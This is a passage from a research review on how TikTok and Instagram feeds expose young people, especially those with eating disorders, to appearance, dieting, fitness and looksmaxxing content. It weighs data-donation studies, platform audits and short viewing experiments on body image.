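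Averages also hide that a few people had a lot of these videos in their feeds, while most had little. In the 2026 study, the median share was 0.3%, a quarter of the mean, and individual shares ranged from zero to 20.2%. The person with the highest share accounts for about two-fifths of the group's average share. That person was not an especially heavy user. Nobody in the study received more than 157 of these videos, so a person whose feed was one-fifth these videos cannot have received more than about 780 videos in total that month.

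It is not clear whether more exposure goes with worse illness. In 2024 Griffiths and colleagues found that people whose feeds leaned more towards the four kinds of video had more severe symptoms. In 2026 they found no significant association between symptoms and either the number or the share of videos promoting eating disorders. But that study had only 42 people, so it had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.41 or stronger. Both results could be right. When patients and controls are analysed together, a correlation can arise simply because the patients are both more ill and more exposed, even if exposure and severity are unrelated among patients.

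### Meta's study of 1,149 teenagers

Meta can see what its users are shown without asking them to donate data. In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* described an internal document about a study by Meta's researchers. During the 2023–24 school year, they asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then sampled the posts those teenagers saw over three months and, according to Asianet Newsable, reviewed them by hand.

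The researchers looked for content they called "eating disorder adjacent", which covered posts with "prominent display" of the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and material related to disordered eating or negative body image. The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* notes that Instagram does not ban such posts. But parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta they considered them potentially harmful.

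Of the 1,149 teenagers, 223 said they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. The Chinese-language news site cnyes, summarising the Reuters story, reports that this content made up 10.5% of what these teenagers saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. That would be 21 of every 200 posts for the first group and about seven for the second.

The 223 were about a fifth of the sample. If teenagers in both groups looked at the same number of posts on average, the 223 account for about 43% of all views of this content. Exposure was therefore concentrated among those who felt worst, but most of the views still came from the 926 teenagers who did not report the problem.

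The researchers warned that the correlation they found did not show that Instagram made the teenagers feel worse, and that some of the teenagers might be looking for the content. They also noted that these teenagers saw a good deal of material that Meta's own advisers recommended limiting. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study reflected the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building a safer platform. He also pointed to Meta's announcement that it would try to keep what teenagers see in line with PG-13 film standards.

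Meta's result is harder to interpret than the TikTok comparison because of how Meta formed its groups. Griffiths and colleagues grouped people by whether they had an eating disorder. Meta grouped them by how they felt after using Instagram, which may itself depend on what Instagram showed them. If one of two equally confident teenagers happened to get more body-focused posts and started to feel bad as a result, Meta would place that teenager in the "vulnerable" group. It would then find a gap in exposure even though neither teenager was more vulnerable at the outset.

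The label is also broad. A swimwear photograph might count, so the 10.5% does not measure dieting content and cannot be compared with the 1.2% from TikTok.

The teenagers who felt worst also saw more posts that Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, or harm and suffering, which makes it less clear that the recommender had picked up on body worries in particular. According to cnyes, these posts made up 27% of what they saw, nearly twice the share for the others. Perhaps insecurity about one's body goes along with wider distress, and the feed reflects both. But the two groups might also differ in age, in the accounts they follow or in how they use the app, and any of these could increase several kinds of sensitive content.

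### Engagement, recommendations and symptoms among students

If behaviour drives these differences, people who engage more with appearance content should get more of it. *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) examined this among 230 undergraduates, 78% of them women. The students completed questionnaires on eating disorder symptoms and upward comparison, along with a new measure of their TikTok activity.

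Dondzilo and colleagues tested three linked associations and found support for each. Students who engaged more with content about appearance and eating reported that more of their recommended videos dealt with those themes. Students with more such recommendations made more upward comparisons, and those who compared more had more symptoms. Average screen time and a general habit of engaging actively with posts were not associated with symptoms or comparison. This agrees with the Melbourne finding that patients and controls used TikTok equally.

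The study suggests that the subject of the videos matters more than the hours spent watching them. But it surveyed people only once, so it cannot show which of the linked factors came first.

### What test accounts received

Audits can settle part of this question because an account's behaviour comes before the videos it is shown. Several groups have created new accounts, used them in ways that signalled an interest in weight or mood, and recorded the recommended videos.

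Utrecht University's *TikTok’s recommendation algorithm is harmful to people prone to eating disorders* describes an audit that the university's Data School ran with a Dutch magazine and a television news service. They created 12 automated accounts that initially showed an interest in dieting, fitness or slim women, as many healthy people do. Within half an hour, the accounts were getting a constant stream of videos related to eating disorders.

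In mid-2025 TikTok banned a popular hashtag that promoted thinness, after European regulators warned that it spread unrealistic body images and extreme weight loss. Michigan Public reported that TikTok told NPR it had blocked search results for the tag. Searches for it now lead to an eating disorder charity. In the same report, Brooke Erin Duffy, who studies social media at Cornell University, said creators find a workaround as soon as a platform acts against a tag.

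Soon afterwards, the campaign group Media Matters for America opened a new TikTok account and searched for several ordinary phrases about losing weight. *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void* (Little, 2025) reports that within a few days the For You page had filled with videos promoting eating disorders, apparently aimed at young women and girls. Some showed dangerously restrictive eating, and others romanticised the physical effects of going hungry.

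This is evidence that such videos could still reach a feed after the ban, but weak evidence of how often they do. Media Matters ran a single account, and the article gives no count of the videos, no comparison account and no description of how the account was used after the searches. The searches were about weight loss, so the test does not show what happens to someone who comes across the subject by chance. A tag ban would do little to a recommender that relies on predicted watch time, because the system can match videos to viewers without using tags.

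Amnesty International's tests in France were more careful, but they concerned sadness and self-harm, not dieting. They are still relevant because TikTok has said it limits concentrations of content on certain topics, including weight loss and sadness. In July and August 2025, a researcher set up three accounts, two female and one male, registered as 13-year-olds. The researcher watched posts about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else, for three to four hours in total.

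TikTok showed all three accounts sad videos in the first five minutes, before they had indicated any preference. Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly everything in their feeds was about mental health, and up to half of it was sad or depressive. All three received posts expressing suicidal thoughts in less than three hours. Amnesty found no sign that TikTok was interrupting these posts with other content. TikTok did not comment on the findings before publication.

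Amnesty then ran 12 automated accounts with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute. Ten replayed parts of one manual account's viewing history, with two accounts for each part, and the other two watched only harmless videos. After the replay, the researchers collected at least 201 recommendations from each account without sending any further response to TikTok, so that collecting the data would not change the feed.

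When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6% of the history, the figure was 16%. Amnesty treats any share of recommendations above the share in the history as overemphasis, which is a debatable standard. The original account watched sad videos twice and skipped most others, so sad videos took up a larger share of its watch time than of its videos. A system that matched recommendations to watch time would also have recommended more than 4.9% sad videos.

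The automated accounts had much milder feeds than the manual ones. Depressive and self-harm content together never passed 21.4%, and the feeds responded less strongly to self-harm videos than to sad ones. Amnesty attributes part of the difference to videos from the original history that had disappeared by the time of the replay. It also suggests that a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated set-up did. The feeds differed even though both sets of accounts were meant to behave the same way, which is a good reason not to treat the exact percentage from any audit as a typical teenager's experience.

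The campaign group Accountable Tech tested Teen Accounts, Instagram's restricted accounts for teenagers, with five members of a youth coalition. Its report *Scary Feeds* reports that over two weeks Instagram recommended body image or disordered eating content to four of the five test accounts, although the default controls on sensitive content were on. This figure doesn't show how much of that content each account received.

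### Does unequal exposure mean that the recommender is at fault?

A gap would appear even if the recommender only showed people what they went looking for, so these gaps alone don't establish that it targets vulnerable people.

Some vulnerable people look for this content themselves. In a study described in the 2026 review, Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Students with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. In another study in the review, Pruccoli and colleagues asked 78 children and adolescents with eating disorders about their social media use. Those who said that TikTok had lowered their self-esteem were more likely to have searched for dieting and recovery content. The small gap in likes does not rule this explanation out, because people can search for videos and watch them closely without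 liking them.

Yet searching and lingering may explain the first few videos but not the size of the eventual gap. In the toy model of the feedback loop, one user watches dieting posts 1.1 times as long as other posts, and another watches them 1.5 times as long. Their feeds end up 12% and 75% dieting posts. The system applies the same rule to both users and has no information about their health, but it turns a modest difference in watching into a sixfold difference in exposure. The ratios are invented, and nobody has measured real ones in people with eating disorders. The model does show that a feed can reflect both what users wanted and the system's amplification of it.

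How long people watch a post is also a poor guide to whether they want to see it. Parnell and colleagues found "Morbid Curiosity" among the themes of their interviews, which suggests that some people keep watching material they would not choose. Participants in *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing* described engaging with other subjects to "shift the algorithm" and trying to scroll past unwanted posts without triggering more of them. In the French poll, 69% of the young people said they had tried to avoid toxic content, and only about one in five said they had succeeded. These self-reports have the weaknesses described above, but it would be odd for so many people to try to avoid content if their feeds showed them only what they were looking for.

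Audits that use scripted accounts may find a problem that few real users have. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines this possibility for extreme political or conspiratorial content. Audits had found that accounts which blindly follow recommendations arrive at such content, but records of real users suggested that most people who watch it reach it in other ways. The paper presents a simulation in which both findings hold. The recommender offers niche material to users who accept whatever it recommends, but most simulated users get little out of that material and choose something else. The system learns from those choices and recommends the material less.

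How far this applies to dieting videos depends on the viewer. The argument works because most people find extreme content unappealing, and a teenager with no particular interest in weight would probably skip most of what the Media Matters account received. Someone with an eating disorder may linger on such videos almost as consistently as a script would. An audit could therefore greatly overstate the average user's exposure but come fairly close for the small group that matters most. The donated records are at least compatible with this, since most patients' feeds held few videos promoting eating disorders, while such videos made up a fifth of one patient's feed.

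The mental health audit by Jamie and colleagues also suggests that behaviour is the main driver. How quickly the feeds filled with mental health content depended mainly on whether the accounts lingered on it, and little on whether their first searches expressed distress or asked for help. If the same holds for dieting, the recommender could treat vulnerable people differently without identifying them as vulnerable.

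Researchers would have to compare vulnerable people with others who behaved alike to separate the effect of users' behaviour from that of the recommendation system. They could start with account histories donated by patients and controls, estimating watch time as Amnesty did, from the time between one recommendation and the next. Meta has records of its own users' searches, follows and watch time, so it could calculate how much of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups of teenagers remains among those with similar habits.

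Even that calculation could mislead, because earlier recommendations partly shape users' habits. If a feed shows a teenager a series of body-focused posts, the teenager may start to linger on them. An analysis that compares only teenagers who linger equally would leave the feed's influence on that habit out of its estimate. Researchers would need to follow accounts from their first day, or randomly change the feed for some users, to find out how much of the habit the feed had created.

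## What does brief exposure to appearance and fitness content do to self-image?

Vulnerable users see more appearance-focused content than other people do. In randomised experiments, a few minutes of videos that idealise thin or fit bodies usually leave young women slightly less satisfied with their looks than neutral videos do. There is much less evidence for men, and nearly all the evidence covers only the first minutes after viewing.

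### Comparison, internalisation and self-objectification

Most explanations start from social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954. He argued that people naturally tend to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. Later researchers applied the idea to looks. Comparing themselves with someone more attractive (an upward comparison) should make people less satisfied with their own appearance, and a downward comparison should make them more satisfied. *What I eat in a day videos* (2025) describes an experiment by Drivas, Reed and Berndt-Goke (2024) that fits both predictions. Videos of people eating little over a day prompted upward comparisons and worsened viewers' mood, while videos of people eating a lot prompted downward comparisons and improved it.

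Upward comparison does not always hurt. It may inspire people who believe they can reach the ideal, and *Rethinking fitspiration in social media* argues that the damage is greatest when a woman sees a gap between herself and the ideal but cannot close it. Before-and-after pictures suggest that the ideal is attainable, as Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*, so they might affect viewers differently from pictures of a fit body alone.

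Fitness posts don't always motivate viewers, though creators often present them as motivation. *The Impact of Body-Positivity and Body-Checking TikTok Videos on Body Image* (Westenberg and Oberle, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with 108 female students. Those who viewed fitness images felt worse about their bodies than the control group and were no more inclined to exercise. Inspiration can also be harmful, for example when a video inspires someone who already eats too little to eat less.

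Internalisation means adopting a social ideal of appearance as one's own standard. Someone who has internalised a thin ideal judges their body by it even when there is nobody to compare with. In the widely used tripartite influence model, pressure from media, family and peers leads people to compare themselves with others and to internalise ideals. Both make people less satisfied with their bodies, which can lead to disordered eating. If the model is right, repeated viewing gradually strengthens the ideal, and people who already hold it react more strongly to each video. Blackburn and Hogg (2024) suggest in *#ForYou?* that TikTok users may internalise ideals especially readily, because many creators are ordinary people of about the viewer's age.

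The psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed the idea of self-objectification, the habit of seeing one's own body as an observer would and treating its appearance as a measure of one's worth. Unlike comparison theory, their idea implies that even a kind post about bodies could do some harm, because it keeps the viewer's attention on looks.

### Experiments with TikTok videos

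Blackburn and Hogg recruited 273 women aged 18 to 28 in 2021, most of them in Australia. They randomly assigned 126 to watch a seven-to-eight-minute video compilation, with about six minutes of content encouraging disordered eating and one minute of fitness content. The other 147 watched clips of nature, cooking, animals and comedy. Before and after watching, the women rated their satisfaction with their bodies at that moment on a nine-point scale. The average fell from 4.10 to 3.66 in the first group and from 4.39 to 4.22 in the control group.

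The first group's score fell 0.27 points more than the control group's, a difference of about 0.16 SD. Internalisation of appearance ideals rose in the first group and fell slightly in the control group, also a difference of about 0.16 SD. These effects are small for such extreme material, which makes up only a small part of most patients' feeds and even less of other people's.

The fall in the control group was unexpected. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that answering the same questions twice made the women more critical of their bodies. They also note that two minutes of the neutral compilation showed arms, legs or hands, which may have been enough to prompt comparison.

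In Westenberg and Oberle's control group, by contrast, dissatisfaction fell. They showed 296 female students about two minutes of one of three kinds of TikTok video: fit women examining their own bodies from various angles, body-positive messages, or, for the control group, clips of subjects such as animals, weather and travel. Dissatisfaction was almost unchanged among the women who watched the body-examining videos, and fell by about one point, on a scale from 5 to 25, in the other two groups. Westenberg and Oberle conclude that the body-examining videos caused greater dissatisfaction, which is true relative to the other videos but not to how the women felt beforehand.

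The harm such an experiment measures therefore depends on what the control group watches. If a feed replaces funny animal videos with videos of people examining their waists, a user may miss out on a small lift in mood but feel no worse than before opening the app. The user is still worse off than if they had watched the animal videos, but would not notice this by only comparing their feelings before and after scrolling.

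Results for fitness videos are mixed. Pryde and Prichard (2022) showed 120 women aged 17 to 25 either fitness videos or art videos from TikTok. According to *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, the fitness group compared their appearance with others' more and were in a worse mood than the art group, but were no more dissatisfied with their bodies. Pryde and Prichard did find an indirect effect using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Fitness videos increased comparison, which was associated with greater dissatisfaction.

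Both findings can be true if the comparisons lowered satisfaction while something else in the videos raised it. Blackburn and Hogg propose that watching bodies move draws attention to what a body can do, which tends to improve body image. Kruger and colleagues list the experiment among those that found lower body satisfaction, but that describes only the indirect effect through comparison.

The mediation result also has a weakness common in this field. Pryde and Prichard randomly assigned the videos, but not how much the women compared themselves with others. Those who compared most may already have been the least happy with their bodies, in which case comparison would predict dissatisfaction without causing it.

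Even so, comparison has better support than internalisation as the intermediate step. *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image* (Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies consistently found that comparison plays this role, while results for internalisation are mixed. In Pryde and Prichard's experiment, women who had already internalised a fit ideal did not react more strongly to the videos, although the internalisation account predicts they would.

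The experiment in *What I eat in a day videos* tested the effect of showing the creator's body in a popular kind of food video. Researchers at Florida State University showed 78 female students six silent 18-second clips. Three clips showed only food. The other three opened with three seconds of the creator's body, which was thin for some participants and muscular for others. After the clips with a body, the women scored 0.88 points higher on a seven-point measure of body dissatisfaction and 0.43 points higher on intention to eat less. Judging by the spread of scores in the paper, these differences are roughly 0.8 and 0.3 standard deviations.

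The first figure is probably too high. One of the four questions about dissatisfaction asked whether viewers wanted a body like that of the person in the video, which makes little sense after a clip with no person in it. Answers to that question would differ between the two kinds of clip even if nobody felt worse. The result for eating intentions does not have this problem, but it is based on only two questions, whose answers were modestly related.

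Women with more concerns about their body shape reacted more strongly to seeing a body. A woman who scored 50 points higher on a questionnaire about these concerns, with scores from 34 to 204, had an extra rise in dissatisfaction of about 0.35 points. The women filled in the questionnaire after watching the videos, so the videos may have influenced their answers. But Ladwig and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which women with and without self-reported eating disorders responded equally badly to fitness content. It is therefore uncertain whether the people who see the most of this content are also the most sensitive to each post.

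### How large is the effect overall?

Older research on magazines, television and other media found effects of a similar size. *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts* reports the results of a meta-analysis that combined 77 studies of women and thin-ideal media. Exposure was associated with 0.28 standard deviations (SD) more body dissatisfaction, 0.39 SD more internalisation of the thin ideal and 0.30 SD more disordered attitudes to eating. Because the meta-analysis included surveys as well as experiments, the media may not have caused all of these differences.

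A newer meta-analysis by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on young women. According to Kruger and colleagues, it found that idealised bodies in TikTok videos harmed body image more than those in Instagram photos. Video may be more absorbing, or it may show a body from more angles. But the experiments on each platform also used different posts and participants, which could explain part of the gap.

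### Do body-positive and body-neutral posts help?

Body-positive posts encourage people to love their bodies, including the parts they see as flawed. Body-neutral posts play down appearance and encourage people to value what their bodies can do. If self-objectification is a large part of the problem, body-neutral posts should work better, because body-positive posts are still about looks.

In *Combating weight-stigmatization in online spaces*, Kilby and Mickelson (2025) showed each of 326 US adults who used TikTok five minutes of body-positive, body-neutral, weight-stigmatising or travel videos. About 61% of participants were cisgender women, and the rest were transgender, non-binary or otherwise gender-diverse. The weight-stigmatising videos featured thin creators promoting dieting, exercise for weight loss and slimming clothes, but nothing that openly encouraged disordered eating, so they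 resemble common appearance-focused content more closely than Blackburn and Hogg's compilation does.

| Videos | Body dissatisfaction before (0–100) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-positive | 53.8 | 45.7 | −8.0 |
| Body-neutral | 58.7 | 51.3 | −7.4 |
| Travel | 54.0 | 49.5 | −4.5 |
| Weight-stigmatising | 58.1 | 61.1 | +3.0 |

Dissatisfaction rose in the weight-stigmatising group, but not statistically significantly, and fell significantly in the other three groups. After adjusting for starting scores, Kilby and Mickelson found that those three groups ended less dissatisfied than the weight-stigmatising group, by about 0.38 SD for body-positive videos, 0.33 for body-neutral videos and 0.25 for travel videos. Neither kind of body-acceptance video did significantly better than the travel videos. Westenberg and Oberle likewise found body-positive videos no better than their neutral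 clips.

Participants who watched body-acceptance videos came to appreciate their bodies' abilities more, while the travel group showed no significant change. But the body-acceptance group also thought about their own appearance as much as the weight-stigmatising group did, though more positively. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much they thought about their looks, both groups averaged between 2.3 and 2.4, compared with 0.7 for the travel group. For someone who is trying to stop thinking about their body, a feed full of travel videos may be a better choice than one full of body-acceptance videos.

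The prediction that body-neutral posts would reduce self-objectification more than body-positive posts has only weak support. Only body-neutral videos produced significantly lower self-objectification than weight-stigmatising videos, but the body-neutral and body-positive groups did not differ significantly. The paper also reports the body-positive result inconsistently, as a fall in the text but a slight rise in the table of averages. In another TikTok experiment, *#SexyBodyPositive*, body-positive videos raised body satisfaction whether or not they were sexualised, and self-objectification did not differ between the groups.

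Real feeds may contain a less helpful mix of videos than these experiments did. Kilby and Mickelson chose their body-acceptance videos by hand and rejected those with mixed messages. Harriger and colleagues analyzed 342 TikTok videos tagged as body-positive and found that 67.8% contained no body-positive theme, according to Kruger and colleagues. A recommender that served more videos with this tag would not necessarily show people the kind of videos the experiments tested.

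Participants in Kilby and Mickelson's study said they were less interested in seeing more of the weight-stigmatising videos than of any other kind. These are stated preferences, however, and a feed that uses watch time might rank the videos differently for the same people.

### Can training protect viewers?

Another approach is to change how people respond to appearance-focused content. Ladwig and colleagues developed a four-week online course for women with raised eating disorder symptoms. Small groups met a therapist or trainee therapist once a week for about an hour. The women practised shifting attention away from perceived flaws, spotting edited pictures, letting negative thoughts pass and arguing against body ideals. They also wrote about what their bodies allow them to do.

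The researchers randomly assigned 157 women to the course or a waiting list. Before the four weeks and again afterwards, the women rated their body dissatisfaction, looked at 30 Instagram fitness posts, and then rated it again. The table shows how much the posts raised their dissatisfaction, in points on a nine-point scale, among the 84 women who completed the study.

| Group | Rise at the first test | Rise at the second test |
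|---|---|---|
| Course (38 women) | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Waiting list (46 women) | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The reaction to the posts shrank significantly more in the course group than in the waiting group, but the 0.35-point difference between the groups at the second test was not statistically significant on its own. The course may well reduce the effect of fitness posts, but the trial was too small to show by how much.

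Eating disorder symptoms improved more clearly. The course group's average score fell from 21.4 to 16.7, while the waiting group's barely changed from about 20, and the groups differed by 0.53 SD at the end. The course group's final average was still above 15, the cutoff for a probable eating disorder.

Several features of the trial could make the course look better than it is. The women knew whether they were receiving help, which can improve what people report. A third of the course group dropped out between the first and last questionnaires, compared with 12% of the waiting group, although an analysis that included everyone assigned to either group gave a similar pattern. More than half of the women who finished were also receiving treatment for a mental disorder. Ladwig and colleagues measured the results one week after the last session and did no later follow-up.

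Blackburn and Hogg support teaching people to view such content critically, but argue that regulating the platforms would be more effective, because training leaves users to cope with material that companies still profit from.

### Men and the muscular ideal

Men make up 55.7% of TikTok's users, according to figures in the 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues, but most exposure experiments leave them out. In 2021, de Valle and colleagues combined 38 experiments on social media images. *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image* notes that most of these experiments included only women. *What I eat in a day videos* initially selected clips of thin and muscular men, but used only the clips of women in its final analysis.

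The few experiments with men suggest they may react similarly. Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, showed 226 people three minutes of Instagram images with either conventionally ideal bodies or diverse ones. Across the whole sample, body dissatisfaction rose after the ideal bodies and fell after the diverse ones. The ideal images also worsened women's mood. Men's mood worsened too, but the change was not statistically significant.

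Only about 40 participants were men. A simple comparison of two groups of 20 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 SD or larger. That is several times the typical effect in women, so this study could easily have missed a real effect in men. Limniou, Duckett and Mitchell (2025), in *TikTok fitspiration and fitness ideal internalisation*, also looked for gender differences and found that body satisfaction fell after participants watched fitness content on TikTok.

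Researchers may also be asking men the wrong questions. Many scales concern weight and thinness, and Westenberg and Oberle's participants chose their ideal body from nine figures ranging from very thin to very large. A man who wants to be heavier and more muscular could look satisfied on such a measure, or as though he wanted to gain fat. Muscle dysmorphia is the extreme case, a disorder in which a person becomes preoccupied with the idea that their body is too small or not muscular enough. The review by Griffiths and colleagues mentions a system that Chu and colleagues built to detect TikTok videos promoting this disorder, because keyword moderation often misses them. Detecting the videos does not show how they affect the men who watch them.

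There is slightly more evidence on how women respond to muscular bodies. In the experiment on food videos, thin bodies increased women's dissatisfaction by 0.39 points more than muscular ones did, after the researchers adjusted for existing body concerns. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant. Both kinds of body made the women want to eat less, with no clear difference between them. The course that Ladwig and colleagues tested weakened women's attachment to a thin ideal but not to a muscular one.

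### From a few minutes to everyday use

Participants in these experiments can often guess what the researchers expect, especially when they answer questions about their body, watch several minutes of video of very thin women and then answer the same questions again. Kilby and Mickelson's consent form also told participants that the study concerned body image and social media.

Westenberg and Oberle's results suggest that answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. When asked how the videos had made them feel, the body-examining group gave answers about 1.5 SD more negative than the control group's. The groups differed far less in how they rated their own bodies, and not at all in the gap between their current and ideal figures. Participants guessing what the researchers expected cannot easily explain all of these results, because participants who wanted to confirm those expectations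 would have reported greater dissatisfaction after the body-examining videos, and on average the group did not.

The viewing is also artificial. Researchers choose the videos and play them one after another, whereas a TikTok user can skip any video within a second. This could make effects larger in the laboratory than in everyday use. Personalisation could make everyday effects larger instead, because a real feed may show each person the bodies they find hardest to stop looking at. Griffiths and colleagues therefore call for experiments that come closer to personalised feeds.

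The young women who dominate these samples are also mostly white, and many are students, as Kruger and colleagues note. Kilby and Mickelson's sample is older, with an average age of 35. Dropout can also skew a sample. Of the 838 people who agreed to take part in Blackburn and Hogg's study, 555 gave incomplete answers, and most of those who left did so during questionnaires about their bodies or eating, before seeing any videos. If these questions upset them, the study lost some of the people most likely to react to the videos.

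Despite these problems, the experiments show that some appearance-focused videos make some young women feel worse about their bodies, at least briefly, than other videos would. This establishes part of the second link, from exposure to feeling. The experiments do not test the first link, because researchers chose the videos, or the third, because the experiments end within minutes.

Whether brief dips matter in the long run depends on how completely people recover from them. Suppose an evening's viewing lowers someone's body satisfaction by 0.16 SD, as in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment. If the effect is gone by morning, a year of such evenings has no lasting effect. If 1% of each dip remains, the losses add up to about 0.6 SD after a year, a medium-sized effect. People might also get used to the videos, so that later evenings have less effect. All of these possibilities would produce the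 same result in an experiment that ends after eight minutes.

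## When does self-improvement, wellness and mental health content help, and when does it harm?

The experiments on self-image mostly used videos that displayed bodies. Much of a real feed looks more like advice on how to eat, train, use time or cope with anxiety, and some people benefit from following it. The same advice can do harm when it is wrong, when it sets a standard few people could meet, or when it keeps someone's attention on one weakness for weeks. Researchers know much more about what these posts contain than about how they affect viewers. Content analyses, in which researchers sort posts by theme, are the most common way of studying eating disorder material on TikTok, according to the 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues.

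### Dieting presented as wellness

*Food and mood*, an article on "clean eating" posts and women's body satisfaction, describes clean eating as a diet of mainly unprocessed food in which people come to label foods as good or bad. In posts about food, a weight-loss diet can look like a health habit, because someone who gives up sweets to lose weight can post the same video as someone who gives them up for their health.

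Flinders University's *Eat like me to look like me* describes how Katie Porteous and colleagues analysed 300 TikTok and Instagram videos. In May 2025 they collected the first 50 videos under each of three popular healthy-living tags on each platform. Jordan News' *"Healthy Eating" Posts Are Fueling Food Obsession on TikTok and Instagram* notes that they chose videos by and for women. About 36% of the videos showed a diet. Only 11% of all the videos gave weight loss as the diet's purpose, while 20% gave fitness and 10% gave wellness. Yet 63% of the videos treated the body as an object to look at. About 29% laid down food rules, 20% described food in moral terms, and only 15% gave balanced messages about eating.

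Porteous and colleagues compare these messages to the attitudes found in orthorexia nervosa, an unhealthy fixation on eating foods that seem healthy or pure. The resemblance doesn't show that the videos cause the condition. *Orthorexia nervosa and social media* (2026), a review, found a lack of studies on how the condition develops and called for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

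The researchers rated 68% of the 300 videos as misleading and 13% as accurate. The ratings differed greatly depending on the creator's qualifications.

| Rating | Qualified creators (66 videos) | Unqualified creators (234 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 43.9% | 4.7% |
| Misleading | 40.9% | 75.6% |
| Harmful | 1.5% | 6.8% |

Even so, qualified creators misled viewers almost as often as they informed them. These ratings involve judgement, although a second researcher who coded a fifth of the videos agreed closely with the first. A tag search also can't show which videos reach people's feeds.

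*Unqualified Advice and Product Promotions* (2025) examined content closer to what people really watch. Researchers at the University of Wollongong asked young Australian adults which health accounts they followed on Instagram, then read the 20 latest posts from each of 71 creators. About 55% of the creators listed no relevant qualification, and 48% spoke in the style of an expert. The advice often conflicted. Some creators told followers to stop feeling guilty about food, which is close to what a therapist might say, and others made pseudo-scientific claims. Among the 42 people who completed the survey, those who spent longer on Instagram or TikTok did not report more influence on their eating, but a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a group that small.

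Inaccurate posts may also spread further. NutraIngredients' *The TikTok effect on nutrition awareness* (2025) describes an analysis of TikTok posts in which weight-loss advice was the least accurate. Inaccurate posts drew significantly more interaction than accurate ones, which the researchers took as a sign that TikTok's algorithm amplifies sensational content regardless of its accuracy. It could equally mean that viewers like sensational claims, since interaction doesn't measure how often TikTok showed each post.

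Some evidence suggests that wellness posts affect eating. *Risk of Instagram dieting trends on eating behaviour and body satisfaction* (2024) concludes that seeing clean-eating and food-diary posts just once may encourage disordered eating behaviour, especially in women aged 18 to 21. The posts did not change body satisfaction scores. If these findings hold up, an experiment that measures only how people feel about their looks could miss the effect of wellness posts on eating.

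### Fitness, muscle and looks

The fitness content young men see often includes ideas about what a man should be. *Inside the manosphere*, a report by the men's health charity Movember, draws on TikTok histories donated by 142 men aged 16 to 25 in Australia, the UK and the US. Researchers watched and coded more than 2,000 videos from these histories.

| Kind of video | Share | Videos in a feed of 90 a day |
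|---|---|---|
| Everyday interests such as sport, fitness, gaming and fashion | 37.7% | 34 |
| Masculine status: wealth, dominance, strength and emotional toughness | 4.89% | 4 or 5 |
| Dangerous health behaviour, hatred or violence | 0.87% | Fewer than 1 |

The last column applies the shares to a feed of 90 videos a day, roughly the median for TikTok users. On average, most of what these men saw was ordinary, but a few men's feeds may have looked very different.

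Movember also says that the algorithm leads young men to the harsher material without their looking for it. A viewing history alone can't establish that, because it doesn't record why each video was shown. The charity quotes a 16-year-old writer, Josh Sargent, who remembers his feed moving within a few swipes from harmless fitness videos to rigid standards that a man had to meet to be valued. That would be a rabbit hole as well as a content bubble, but it is one person's memory, and the published proportions don't show how many feeds moved this way.

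Flinders University's *TikTok’s muscle dream is a nightmare for young men* (2026) describes an experiment by Nepheli Beos, Eva Kemps and Ivanka Prichard that directly tested how fitness and supplement videos affect men. Beos says that idealised fitness content can undermine young men's satisfaction and encourage substance use. The experiment measured men's intentions to use muscle-building substances, and many people who form an intention never act on it. Still, it suggests that the harm may extend beyond how men rate their bodies to what they plan to take.

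"Looksmaxxing" means systematically trying to become as attractive as possible, and is mainly practised by young men and teenage boys. It ranges from skin care and exercise to surgery and other drastic changes. The word comes from forums for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and the trend reached TikTok in the early 2020s.

*When Help Is Harm* (2025), a study led by the sociologist Michael Halpin, examined 8,072 comments on a looksmaxxing forum with six million unique visitors a month. According to Dalhousie University (2025), where Halpin works, users inspect each other's photographs for flaws and recommend fixes. Members criticised details such as facial asymmetry and urged one another to alter their bodies substantially. They treated men who fell short as failures, and some comments encouraged self-harm. Halpin and colleagues conclude that such communities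 harm the men who take part. The comments are good evidence of cruelty, but the researchers did not track anyone's health, and men who join may already be very unhappy with their looks.

A feed can show people ideas they have never heard of, from forums they did not choose to visit. Dolan (2026), in *Study outlines the five-stage pipeline Clavicular used to spread “diagnostic masculinity”*, summarises Dag Øivind Madsen's case study of how this happened, which traced one livestreamer's rise between December 2025 and July 2026. The streamer produced hours of live video, and a network of "clippers", many of them paid, cut it into short clips for other apps. Scandals then drew in news outlets, which explained the forum's slang to their audiences. Recommenders, paid distribution and the press all helped spread the ideas. Madsen did not measure how many viewers took them up.

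In PBS's *Looksmaxxing may point to deeper body image issues in young men*, a mental health professional writes that looksmaxxing behaviour looks "suspiciously like" symptoms of eating disorders and of body dysmorphic disorder, in which a person becomes preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. This is an informed opinion, not a count of diagnoses, but it suggests asking boys who follow these routines about distress and eating, since adults may mistake the routines for ordinary grooming.

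### Productivity and self-discipline

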